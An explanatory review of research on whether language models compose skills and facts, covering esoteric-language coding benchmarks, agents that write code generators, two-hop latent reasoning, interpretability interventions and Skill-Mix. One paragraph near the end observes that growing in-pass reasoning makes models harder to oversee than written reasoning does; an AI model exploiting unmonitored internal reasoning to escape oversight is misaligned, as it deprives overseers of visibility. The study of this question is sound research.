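The five models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on a very high reasoning setting (xhigh), o4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5. Every prompt included documentation for the language. One method supplied nothing else, and another added three solved programs. The other three methods let the model revise its program up to five times after an interpreter had run it. In the simplest, the model received the interpreter's output directly. Another added a second model's written criticism, and the third divided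 the work between a planner, a coder and a critic.

The best score was 11.2%, from GPT-5.4 xhigh on Befunge-98 with direct feedback. It solved nine of the 80 problems, all Easy. No model solved a Medium, Hard or Extra-Hard problem in any of the five languages by any method. Allowing eight independent attempts at each problem barely helped.

Sharma and Chopra report that the three solved programs added 0.8 percentage points on average. Their results table implies a smaller gain of 0.25 points, from 26 to 31 solutions out of 2,000. A workshop abstract for *EsoLang-Bench* concluded that worked examples mainly activate what a model learned in training and do not enable genuine learning.

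The examples make that conclusion doubtful. According to the paper, they gave away no answers, but its list of examples includes three of the benchmark's Easy problems for each language, one of which is printing "Hello World". If the list is accurate, a model could have solved those three problems by copying from its prompt. Yet no model solved even one problem in Whitespace, which suggests a problem more basic than a failure to learn.

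### Code that does not parse and code that does the wrong thing

A program can fail because it breaks the language's grammar and the interpreter can't run it, or because it runs but gives the wrong output. When GPT-5.4 xhigh had only the documentation, 70–100% of its attempts in Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare broke the grammar. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, only 15–20% did, and 35–60% ran but gave the wrong output. Most of the remaining failures crashed partway through.

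One published attempt at adding two integers in Brainfuck shows the second problem. The model wrote `,>,[<+>-]<.`, which reads two characters, adds their codes and prints the result. The loop in the middle correctly does the same job as the one explained above. But given "5 7", the program adds the code for 5 to the code for the space after it. The model used a standard pattern for addition but did not account for the input format. After receiving the interpreter's output, it corrected the program and passed all six tests.

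Errors like this are not returns to a default, and neither are the misplaced pointers that Sharma and Chopra found in other programs. A clearer case of returning to a default occurred in Whitespace. Even when the prompt demanded only spaces, tabs and line breaks, the models added an English introduction and the markers that usually surround code in a chatbot's answer, as if the program were in an ordinary language.

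Some of the grammar errors may be partly due to the test. The paper says in one place that Whitespace ignores visible characters and in another that they are fatal. Even if they were ignored, the programs might still have failed, because the spaces between the English words would count as commands. The paper's sample solution in Shakespeare sets a value with the line "You are 72", a form that the same team's later reference card lists as invalid.

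### The same problems with files and tools

In June 2026 an overlapping team (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*) gave the problems to coding agents, which are models that can edit files and run commands over many steps. Each agent worked through all 80 problems in order and kept its files from one problem to the next. It could run code any number of times, but it had only three submissions per problem and was told only how many of the six tests each submission passed. The team left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow.

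| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 xhigh | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 87.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 15.0% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5.0% | 11.3% |

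GPT-5.4 xhigh failed one problem out of 320. Its score on Whitespace rose from 0% to 100%, so the earlier score was not due to an inability to write Whitespace programs. In two repeat sessions, no agent's score in any language varied by more than two problems.

The agents' scores differed far more on the esoteric languages than on ordinary coding tests. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real bugs in Python projects, the same six scored between 73.0% and 79.6%. Kimi K2.5 was within two points of GPT-5.4 xhigh there but 88 points behind it on the esoteric languages. The range was wider on Terminal-Bench 2.0, at 33 points, and on LiveCodeBench, at 44. Haiku accounts for most of the LiveCodeBench range, since the other five scored between 81.5% and 84.7%.

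The result shows that models with similar scores in a familiar language can differ greatly in how well they cope with an unfamiliar one. But a wide spread in scores does not by itself make a test better. These problems have a threshold, because an agent can solve only a few of them until it finds a reliable way to handle numbers, and can then solve dozens.

### Python programs that write Brainfuck

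The strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck and Befunge-98 code instead of writing it directly. Nothing in the prompt suggested this practice, which is called metaprogramming.

Opus 4.6 wrote its first three Brainfuck programs by hand. For the fourth problem, adding two integers, it submitted a handwritten 1,884-character program, which failed. It then wrote a Python script that generated a 24,500-character program, which passed every test.

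The generator gave names to the cells and kept track of the pointer. If one number was in cell 3 and another in cell 7, Opus no longer had to count the steps between them. It could call a Python function that wrote `[-<<<<+>>>>]` to add one cell to the other. Larger functions, built from smaller ones, stored numbers as separate decimal digits with a sign, compared them and printed them.

If a model wrote each of the 24,500 characters correctly 99.99% of the time, independently, it would get them all right only about 9% of the time. With a generator, the model has to get each pattern right only once, and Python repeats it without error.

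Sharma and colleagues tested how much the generators mattered by forbidding them. Out of 80 Brainfuck problems, Opus then solved 27, down from 64, and GPT-5.4 xhigh solved 29, down from 79. The ban also removed the agents' command line, so part of the drop may come from having fewer ways to test a program. The generators did not have to be written in Python. Opus solved 63 problems with generators in JavaScript and 55 with generators in Rust, while GPT-5.4 xhigh solved 77 and 79.

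Even the restricted scores are well above the earlier ones. GPT-5.4 xhigh had solved at most five Brainfuck problems in EsoLang-Bench, all Easy. Of the 29 solved by hand, at least nine must have come from the harder tiers, which had seemed out of reach.

### Advice and helper code for weaker agents

Weaker agents might have failed because they never thought of writing a generator, or because they couldn't build one. To find out which, Sharma and colleagues gave three of them written advice drawn from Opus's work. The advice was to treat Python as a compiler, store numbers as decimal digits, and fix the generator instead of its output. In another condition, the agents also got helper code that contained no solutions to the problems.

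| Agent | Brainfuck: alone | With advice | With advice and code | Befunge-98: alone | With advice | With advice and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The advice made almost no difference. On Brainfuck, the code gave Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini the functions they had been unable to build, and they then combined these into dozens of working programs. Haiku could not do this with the same functions. A low score can therefore mean either that a model lacks the functions it needs or that it cannot combine them, and supplying the functions is a way to tell which.

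The Befunge-98 result is harder to explain, because the helper code was only a simulator for trying out programs and the agents already had an interpreter. GPT-5.4 mini still solved 53 more problems with the simulator than without it.

Allowing more test runs did not close the gap between Opus and Haiku. Opus solved more problems as the limit was raised from three runs per problem and eventually removed, but Haiku stayed near the bottom throughout.

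### Composing a solution or avoiding the language

The generators look like composition. The agents knew Python and the algorithms, the prompt described the Brainfuck commands, and the agents combined these into programs that almost certainly did not exist before. The generator also had to represent each command correctly, because a mistake in a basic function would have spread to every program that used it. The agents went on to combine what they had built. In a separate session with looser rules, Opus planned a least common multiple program by reusing its earlier work on greatest common divisors and multiplication, and noted that it would still need division.

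But once the basic functions exist, an agent can do the rest of its reasoning in Python, where all 80 problems are easy for the strongest models. Only a few short patterns remain unfamiliar, and the prompt supplied several of them, including a loop for adding two cells. The plan may not be new either, since hobbyists have long published compilers that produce Brainfuck, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they can't inspect the models' training data. On this reading, the agents succeeded by turning an unfamiliar task into a familiar one, much as GPT-4 used code to look up letters in the scrambled alphabets.

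The right reading depends on what is being tested. If the test is whether GPT-5.4 xhigh can write Brainfuck directly, the generator is a shortcut, and 29 out of 80 is the fairer measure. If the test is whether it can produce a correct program in a language with few examples to copy, the generator is a legitimate method that a good human programmer might choose. Using the generator counts as composition, which requires only that known parts work in a new combination, but it is much weaker evidence that the model can work directly in Brainfuck.

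### Rare languages and difficult ones

Sharma and Chopra attribute the low scores in EsoLang-Bench mainly to scarce training data. They argue that difficulty alone should not reduce models' scores to single figures, since models can solve olympiad problems in mathematics. They also point out that grammar errors dominate in the rarer languages and wrong outputs in the more common ones.

The repository counts don't fully support this. Befunge-98 had the highest score, and the paper groups it with the more common languages, but it has fewer repositories than Whitespace (86 against 125). The agents' results match the counts even less. Averaged over all six agents, scores were highest for Whitespace at 84%, about 48% each for Shakespeare and Befunge-98, and lowest for Brainfuck at 35%, although Brainfuck has by far the most repositories.

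The design of the languages explains that order better. Whitespace is written in invisible characters but is otherwise fairly conventional, with commands for reading a whole number, multiplying, dividing and jumping to a label. An agent that writes a short program to produce the right characters has dealt with most of what makes the language strange. Brainfuck is easy to write down, but a programmer has to build even multiplication out of adding and subtracting one.

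*In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (2025) tested models on four rare languages, including Minipy and Pyth, which are close to Python. The researchers had a model solve some problems, checked its solutions by hand and put the correct ones into later prompts as examples. Accuracy rose from 16.7% to 30.8% on Pyth and from 51% to 65% on Minipy. Sharma and Chopra suggest that the examples helped the models reuse their knowledge of Python. That is plausible, but the examples were also chosen to resemble the new problems, whereas EsoLang-Bench used the same three simple programs as examples throughout.

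Models can fail on ordinary-looking code when its operators have unfamiliar meanings. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models small programs in a simplified form of C, with formal rules for what each operator does, and asked for the result of running them. Accuracy reached 90% with the usual rules, but fell by as much as 40 to 60 points when the rules gave familiar operators new meanings and the programs became more complex. That drop overstates the effect of the new meanings alone, because the added complexity also contributed. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) provides a useful control by including one version that swaps operators such as + and − and another that replaces them with new symbols.

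### Ordinary languages with little training data

Practical languages that few people use allow a cleaner test of scarcity, since nobody designed them to be difficult. One example is Form, a language for manipulating mathematical expressions. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, without documentation, none of the models tested wrote a valid Form program for any of 100 tasks. GLM-5.3, also without documentation, completed 46.9% of 32 self-contained tasks that were closer to general symbolic programming. The models evidently knew some Form, but not the idioms that the first set required. So scarcity can prevent a model from writing valid code even in a language made for practical use, at least when the prompt doesn't describe the language.

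Adding training data while leaving the language unchanged gives more direct evidence. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) did this for Gleam and MoonBit, two languages so new that models' training data contained almost no code written in them. Further training on the target language substantially improved the models' programs, so lack of data must have caused part of the earlier difficulty.

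Documentation and practice can replace some of that training. In *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026), agents learned Cangjie, another practical but unfamiliar language, by consulting its documentation and running programs. They did better than models fine-tuned on the language and than models that were automatically given relevant passages. The method depends on good documentation and informative error messages, and the study covers only one language.

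A model is very unlikely to have seen a newly invented language in training. CaseysEvals' *EsoBench* (2025) uses a private language. Models receive a list of its symbols, one example program and that program's output, and have 50 attempts to work out enough of the language to solve a problem. *Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs* (2026) goes further towards separating a language's scarcity from its difficulty. It generates new grammars and writes each program either with ordinary keywords such as "loop" or with random strings, which removes the familiar words without changing the structure.

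## Questions that join two facts never stated together

A request can combine familiar parts without any strange rule or language. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) give the example "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" Researchers call this a two-hop question because answering it requires two facts, that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and that his spouse was Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridge that links the two facts, though the question doesn't name him.

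A model that composes finds the bridge, Lennon, and uses it to look up the second fact. But a model could also get from "Imagine" to Ono without using Lennon, because many articles about the song mention her. An answer reached by this shortcut is a case of retrieval. A two-hop question is therefore a useful probe only if the training text states the two facts separately and doesn't mention the starting name and the answer together.

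### The compositionality gap

In 2022 Ofir Press and colleagues asked models in the GPT-3 family two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts, and measured the "compositionality gap". Among the two-hop questions for which a model answers both single-fact questions correctly, the gap is the share that it gets wrong. If a model answers both single-fact questions correctly for 70 out of 100 two-hop questions, and gets 42 of those 70 two-hop questions right, the gap is 28/70, or 40%.

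Like the product rule, this measure accounts for errors on the individual facts, so a model that always combined the facts it knew would have a gap of zero. Press and colleagues found a significant gap in several models, and Khandelwal and Pavlick later confirmed it in newer ones, including Llama 3 and OLMo 2, on a wider range of tasks.

A model can sometimes answer even an unusual question through a shortcut. Few pages are likely to point out that the United States hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, but many connect Johansson with the United States, so a model could guess the answer from that association. According to Balesni and colleagues, memorised answers can explain much, though not all, of models' success at two-hop questions without written steps. A stricter test would exclude every question whose starting name and answer appear together in the training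 text, but filtering so much text is difficult, so the role of memorisation remains uncertain.

### Teaching a model invented facts

Balesni and colleagues avoided that uncertainty by making up the facts. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on statements about fictional characters, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The two-hop question was where Russ's spouse was born. There were 693 such chains of two facts, and each question and answer appeared in 30 wordings. For 450 chains, the training data also included the two-hop question with its answer, so that the models had examples of joining two facts to learn from. The other 243 were for testing.

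The models recalled the individual facts perfectly and did well on the test questions when they wrote out a chain of thought, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. The two models that allowed a closer check assigned the right city no higher probability than an answer taken at random from another test question.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers in order. If the fact about Hay's birthplace sits in an earlier layer than the fact about Russ's marriage, the model finds the bridge too late to use it. If facts were stored in random layers, about half the pairs would be in the wrong order and accuracy would be near 50%, far above what the models achieved. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order by training the first facts into lower layers and the second facts into higher ones, but the models still failed.

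Llama 3 8B did better when both invented facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt, sometimes answering correctly without written steps. The same-document result is weak evidence of composition, because the model could have learned a direct link from Russ to Showing.

In the more informative mixed case, Llama 3 8B learned invented facts, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and had to join each to a real one, such as who created Scala. It recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. If it had always joined the facts it recalled, it would have answered roughly 64% of the two-hop questions correctly, but it answered only about 20%. No document had connected the fictional person with Scala's creator, so the model must have composed some of the correct answers.

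### Practice at being the second fact

Experiments on small transformers trained from scratch on artificial facts suggest why one real fact made such a difference, a result that surprised Balesni and colleagues. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer model on every fact by itself and on two-hop combinations of some of the facts, then tested it on new combinations. The model eventually succeeded whenever the second fact had appeared in trained combinations, even if it had seen the first fact only by itself. It failed throughout training when it had seen the second fact only by itself.

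Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to which layers look up each fact. When a question needs only one fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers pass it on as output. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the bridge and the upper layers must look up the second fact, but training hadn't taught them to do this for facts that appeared only on their own in training. When the researchers made the model send its results through the same layers a second time, it could use the lower layers for both lookups, and it succeeded on every type of combination.

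This account fits the results with invented facts. The models were trained on Hay's birthplace only as a separate fact, while facts about Scala have probably appeared in many longer chains in ordinary text. In all the mixed cases that Balesni and colleagues report, the invented fact comes first. If the explanation is right, models should fail when the first fact is real and the second is invented. Image models depended on position in a similar way. They could draw new pairs reliably only after seeing objects both above and below others.

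In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught 40,000 artificial facts to a transformer that reuses its layers, but left 2,000 of them (5%) out of every training question that combined facts. The model mastered its training questions after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, it began to find the right bridge for questions with held-out facts, but it didn't reliably use the bridge to reach the answer until about a million steps. When He and colleagues added training questions that used the held-out facts in both positions, the model could do this within 300,000 steps.

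They then taught the trained model 2,000 new facts. It could use a new fact as the first step of a two-hop question almost immediately. When a new fact had to be the second step, the model found the right bridge but not the answer. So even after a million training steps and near-perfect scores on the held-out facts, it had not learned a way of joining facts that worked for every fact it was given.

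In a variant of the experiment, the extra practice used the held-out facts only as the second step. The model again reached high accuracy on the test combinations, but the researchers could no longer find the bridge in its middle layers. This model memorised new facts but could not combine them with old ones. Its accuracy on the original test would not have distinguished it from the earlier model.

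### From Dallas to Austin

Researchers can test whether a large model uses a bridge by looking for it inside the model and then changing it. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) examined each step separately with prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge is Stevie Wonder. The study tested whether the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'" made the model recall Wonder internally, and whether stronger recall of Wonder made the model rely more on its stored information about his mother. The evidence was strong for the first step and moderate for the second, and only the first step improved in larger models.

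In the best-known example, from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The first fact is that Dallas is in Texas, and the second is that the capital of Texas is Austin, so Texas is the bridge.

Single units inside a language model are often hard to interpret, so the researchers trained a stand-in for parts of the model, built from 30 million "features" that each respond to a narrower range of text. They labelled features by looking at the passages that activate them most, grouped similar ones, and traced which groups strengthened which others.

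In the resulting diagram, the "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features. The word "capital" activates features that favour naming some capital. Together, the "Texas" and "capital" features activate features for saying "Austin". The diagram also contains a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas, so the two routes operate in parallel.

A diagram of a stand-in is only a hypothesis about the real model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on Claude itself:

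- **Suppressing "Dallas"** weakened the "Texas" features but left the features for naming a capital almost unchanged. Claude then gave the capitals of other states.
- **Suppressing "capital"** left "Texas" mostly unchanged, and Claude completed the sentence with something other than a capital.
- **Replacing "Texas" with "California"** made Claude answer "Sacramento". The researchers took the California features from the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas.

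The last result is hard to explain if Claude had memorised "Austin" as the ending of this sentence, because the prompt still mentioned Dallas and nothing in it pointed to Sacramento. The second step must have found the capital of whichever state was in the bridge's place, which is what composition requires. A correct answer alone can't show this, since a memorised ending gives the same word. Finding "Texas" inside the model isn't enough either, because the bridge could be present without affecting the answer.

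The swap does not measure how much of the normal answer comes through Texas and how much through the shortcut. It also pushes the model into a state it might never reach by itself. When the researchers inserted places that were not US states, some needed a stronger push to change the answer, which suggests they fit the mechanism less well.

One example also doesn't show how often models work this way. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose to present successful cases. The steps may also be less sequential than the diagram implies. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) argues that models recall several linked facts together, with earlier and later facts each making the other more likely, and then extract the answer. The paper leaves open how much this recall affects the final prediction.

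### A fact the model can state but not use

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, applied interventions to many questions at once. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model that a woman has become a citizen of Japan. The model can then name her country, but when asked for her country's head of state, it may name the leader of her old country or sometimes just answer "Japan". Shi tested three models of seven or eight billion parameters on 213 such questions. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models answered about 30% correctly, compared with 51–54% when the same questions relied on the original facts.

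Shi suspected that fine-tuning had taught the models to say "Japan" without changing the bridge that the second step uses. To test this, Shi ran the sentence "This is about Japan" through the original model and copied its internal state for "Japan" into the fine-tuned model, at the point where the question mentions the woman's country. On questions phrased as sentences to complete, accuracy rose from 21–28% to 35–55%, depending on the model and the training method. When Shi inserted her old country or an unrelated one instead, accuracy was at most 20%. The second step therefore still worked in many cases when it received a usable bridge.

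The repair that Shi proposes adds a term to the training objective:

L = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

Here h is the model's inner state at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of" the woman, and e is the original model's state for "Japan". Reducing L makes the state that the later layers receive for the description more like the one for the country itself. With this term, the models answered 62–71% of the two-hop questions correctly, more than with their original facts.

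The gain supports Shi's diagnosis, but it is weaker evidence that models can learn to compose. The added training uses a description like the one in the test question, so it does much of the first step in advance and leaves something close to a one-fact question about Japan. The result also comes from bridges that the model already knows well, so it doesn't show that the same repair would work for an invented person such as Hay.

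### One pass or several written steps

Chain of thought avoids most of these difficulties, and it also helped with base-9 sums and ciphers. Once a model has written "The performer of 'Imagine' is John Lennon", the name is part of its input. The next pass starts from the first layer, and the model can look up the second fact the way it looked up single facts in training. This is still composition, because the model has to choose the steps and carry the result from one to the next. But it is a different ability from joining two facts within one pass, where the model has to find the bridge early enough for later layers to use it.

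In theory, the difference between answering with and without written steps grows with every added fact. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) shows that a single-layer model can answer a question with any number of hops if it writes out the steps. Without them, it needs either a very wide network or vectors whose length grows exponentially with the number of hops. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained small models to answer in one pass. They found that the amount of training data needed grew exponentially with the number of hops, while the number of layers needed grew linearly.

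Models seem to learn this skill slowly from ordinary training text. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), every model could give a person's birth year almost perfectly, but most stayed near random guessing when the question described the person through someone else. Only the largest model, with eight billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50% accuracy, and it lost most of that advantage when 500 tokens of background text were added to the prompt.

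Much larger models also struggle. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested open models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families with reasoning turned off. They built chains from real facts in Wikidata, a public database, and used only chains for which the model knew every fact. They also removed chains in which Wikidata linked the first item directly to a later one.

| Where the facts were | Two hops | Four or more hops |
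|---|---|---|
| In the model's memory | 37–64% | 12% at most |
| In the prompt, under invented names | 100% | 81% at best with four, 29% at best with six |

The first row is a compositionality gap of 36–63% by Press and colleagues' measure. Accuracy also falls faster with more hops than it would if each join succeeded independently at the same rate. If the best model joined each pair of neighbouring facts 64% of the time, it would answer 0.64³, or about 26%, of four-hop questions. Some two-hop successes may also be shortcuts, since two names can appear on the same web page without being directly linked in Wikidata.

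Facts can be hard to combine even when they are all in the prompt. Detkov and colleagues also listed the connections in a random network and asked for a point exactly two steps from a given one. The three models named a direct neighbour correctly 99–100% of the time, but a point two steps away only 9–40% of the time. The task has no named relations to follow, and the two-step question also requires the model to check that its answer isn't a direct neighbour.

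The strongest commercial models do better. Without writing out steps, GPT-4 correctly answered about 10% of questions such as "Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium?", and Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60%. Gemini's prompt included the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question, and without them it scored 46%. The numbers contain no clue to the answer, but they give the model more positions at which to compute before it replies. Google doesn't let users turn Gemini's reasoning off completely, so some hidden reasoning may also have contributed.

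In informal tests with no reasoning tokens, GPT-6 Astra always solved a puzzle that required it to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname, and name the element with that atomic number. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved it 30% of the time. When Belgrade was replaced with a longer description that started from Albert Einstein's birthplace, Astra's accuracy fell to 20% and Sol's to zero. The models are unlikely to have memorised the answers, because the questions were new and combined facts in unusual ways, but there were only 24 questions.

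This matters for oversight as well as for the study of composition, because people can monitor a model's written reasoning much more easily than its reasoning within a pass. Astra reportedly reuses its layers, the same change that let Zhang and colleagues' small model combine facts it had seen only separately. OpenAI instead attributes the improvement to a more capable model, and accuracy on these questions can't show which explanation is right.

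## Random skill combinations and the pelican on a bicycle

A two-hop question joins two facts, but a request can combine many more parts. In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) asked models to combine up to six language skills in a few sentences. They listed 101 skills, such as metaphor and modus ponens (if P then Q; P; therefore Q), and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and beekeeping. For each request, they picked k skills and one topic at random. Every skill has an entry or listing on Wikipedia, and the prompt defined each one and gave an example, so a model was unlikely to fail because it didn't know a skill.

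One request was for up to three sentences about duelling that showed four skills. GPT-4 wrote as a duellist who called the fight a dance with steel (metaphor) and was as sure of winning as of an object falling to the ground (everyday physics). The duellist claimed to be nimble because most equally renowned fighters are (statistical syllogism), and said only uneven ground could cause a defeat (self-serving bias). The answer was one sentence too long, and GPT-4 corrected the length when asked to check it.

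Each answer could earn k + 3 points: one for each of the k skills, and one each for staying on topic, making sense and using at most k − 1 sentences. The sentence limit prevented a model from giving each skill its own sentence. A request counted as a success if at least one of three attempts earned every point. In a stricter version, an answer earned no point for a skill it mentioned by name, because some models wrote the words "red herring" instead of using one.

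GPT-4 graded most of the answers. When five researchers graded a small sample, they differed from one another about as much as GPT-4 differed from their average. But the scores depended heavily on the grader. GPT-4 gave LLaMA-2 70B full marks on 2% of three-skill requests, while LLaMA-2 70B gave itself full marks on 47%. The scores are therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how often a model succeeds.

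### Which models could combine how many skills

The table shows the percentage of requests for which GPT-4 gave full marks under the stricter rule. The second row leaves out the 17 skills most common in web text.

| Model | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91 | 63 | 45 | 24 | 19 |
| GPT-4, rarer skills only | 95 | 66 | 48 | 12 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 43 | 10 | 1 | 0 | not tested |
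| Xwin-LM 70B | 36 | 11 | 2 | 1 | not tested |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 25 | 1 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 5 | 0 | 0 | not tested | not tested |

Xwin-LM had just overtaken GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a popular test of written answers, but here it did about as well as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Yu and colleagues see such gaps as a sign that developers had trained for the leaderboards. The gaps may also arise because the tests measure different abilities.

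The idea for Skill-Mix came partly from *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023), which argues that competence at combinations of skills emerges at about the same scale as competence at the skills themselves. According to Yu and colleagues, the theory implies that the number of skills a model can combine roughly doubles when the model grows tenfold. Results from the three LLaMA-2 models fit the general pattern of larger models combining more skills, but scores near zero are too coarse to test the predicted rate.

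### Whether the training data could contain the answers

With 100 skills taken five at a time, there are

(100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 75,287,520

possible sets. Pairing each set with 100 topics gives about 7.5 billion requests. That is too many for anyone to write an answer to each, but it doesn't show that the requests are absent from the training data. RedPajama, a public collection of 1.2 trillion tokens that resembles the data behind many models, has up to 50 billion sentences.

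Yu and colleagues therefore estimated how often the skills appear. They sampled three-sentence passages from RedPajama and had GPT-4 judge whether each showed a given skill or topic. Without the common skills, the average skill appeared in at most 1.44% of passages and the average topic in at most 0.22%. If skills and topics occur independently, the expected number of passages that match a particular request is at most

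0.0144ᵏ × 0.0022 × 50,000,000,000.

When this number is well below one, it also limits the share of requests that have any match. Even if GPT-4 had memorised every matching passage and succeeded on all of those requests, any successes beyond that share must be new combinations.

| Skills | Matching passages per request | GPT-4's success rate | Successes that must be new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.7 | 48% | no guarantee |
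| 5 | 0.068 | 12% | at least 43% |
| 6 | 0.001 | 8% | at least 99% |

Yu and colleagues claim only that more than a third of the successes with five skills are new. They conclude that GPT-4 is more than a "stochastic parrot", a model that only stitches together text from its training data. Assuming perfect recall makes the argument cautious in one respect, since no model memorizes every passage, but several other assumptions favour the conclusion.

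The first is the size of the training data. OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4's training data, so RedPajama is a stand-in. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) repeated the estimate for two trillion tokens and found that about 11% of five-skill requests could have a match, almost as many as GPT-4 got right. The guarantee for five skills disappears with slightly more data than that, while the guarantee for six would disappear at about 100 trillion tokens.

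The passages were also shorter than the answers. A five-skill answer can have four sentences, and a longer passage has more room for each skill. If the frequencies of skills and topics grew in proportion to length, there would be about 0.38 matches per five-skill request, well above GPT-4's success rate. There would be about 0.035 per six-skill request, still below GPT-4's success rate.

Independence is harder to check. Yu and colleagues verified it only for pairs, and a small excess in pairs can mean a larger one in bigger sets. Suppose the skills occur only in some kinds of writing, such as speeches and essays, and that this makes each pair 15% more common than chance. Sets of five would then be 1.15⁴, or about 1.75, times as common as chance, which is enough to remove the guarantee for five skills. Pairs would have to be about 2.4 times as common as chance to remove the guarantee for six.

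The success rates are also uncertain. The scores for rarer skills seem to come from only those of the original 100 requests that included no common skill. GPT-4 would then have succeeded on about five of 39 requests with five skills, and about three of 32 with six. Five successes out of 39 are compatible with a true rate from 4% to 27%.

So the evidence at five skills is too weak to show that GPT-4 produced combinations it had never seen. The evidence at six skills is still strong enough after any one of these corrections, but not after all of them together, and it depends on very few answers. Even a new combination may require little connection between the skills. A writer can put a metaphor next to a red herring without relating them, much as an image generator can put a dog next to a potted plant.

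The same estimate implies about 23,000 matching passages for an average two-skill request and over 300 for a three-skill one. LLaMA-2 70B, which trained on about two trillion tokens, still failed most of these requests, so it can't have failed mainly because the combinations were missing from its training data.

### Training on three skills and testing on five

If weaker models have the individual skills but can't combine them, examples of combined skills should help. Zhao and colleagues tested this by training LLaMA-2 13B on 13,957 short texts that GPT-4 had written and graded as perfect. Each text showed one, two or three skills.

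They then tested the model on new topics and on skills it had never seen combined in this training. The training texts combined only literary and rhetorical skills, such as metaphor. The held-out skills came from other categories, such as logic and everyday physics, and appeared in training only one at a time.

| LLaMA-2 13B, held-out skills | 1 skill | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills |
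|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 46% | 28% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| Trained on single skills | 87% | 43% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| Trained on one or two skills | 95% | 75% | 25% | 5% | 2% |
| Trained on one to three skills | 96% | 78% | 37% | 9% | 2% |

The second row shows why the researchers needed a control. Training on single skills nearly doubled the model's success on them, but the gain did not fully carry over to pairs. By the product rule, success on pairs should have risen to about 76%, but it reached only 43%. On the literary and rhetorical skills, the same training left success on pairs at about 15%.

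Examples of combinations helped much more, including with numbers of skills that the model had never practised combining. Mistral 7B, a stronger small model, went from 1% to 26% on four held-out skills and from 1% to 13% on five. Texts with three skills were especially useful. LLaMA-2 learned more from 8,000 texts that included some of these than from about 10,000 texts with at most two skills each.

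Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models learned a "meta-skill" of combining, since neither the skills nor the number of skills had to match those in training. Part of what the models learned may be more ordinary, such as how to fit several requirements into a short text without naming them. The training on single skills controls for some of this but gives no practice at using several skills in one sentence. The model also still scored far below the roughly 82% that the product rule predicts for five skills.

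GPT-4 wrote the training texts and graded the results, so it might have favoured models that imitated it. But the score for three skills from the full list also rose when Claude 3 Opus graded, from 7% to 57%, compared with 2% to 33% when GPT-4 graded.

*Skill Neologisms* (2026) taught a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, two skills separately, using one new token for modus ponens and another for statistical syllogism. With both tokens in the prompt, the model did well on both skills in 50 Skill-Mix requests, although it had never trained on the two together. But in the digit tasks of *When Skills Fail to Compose*, models rarely managed two skills in a single call.

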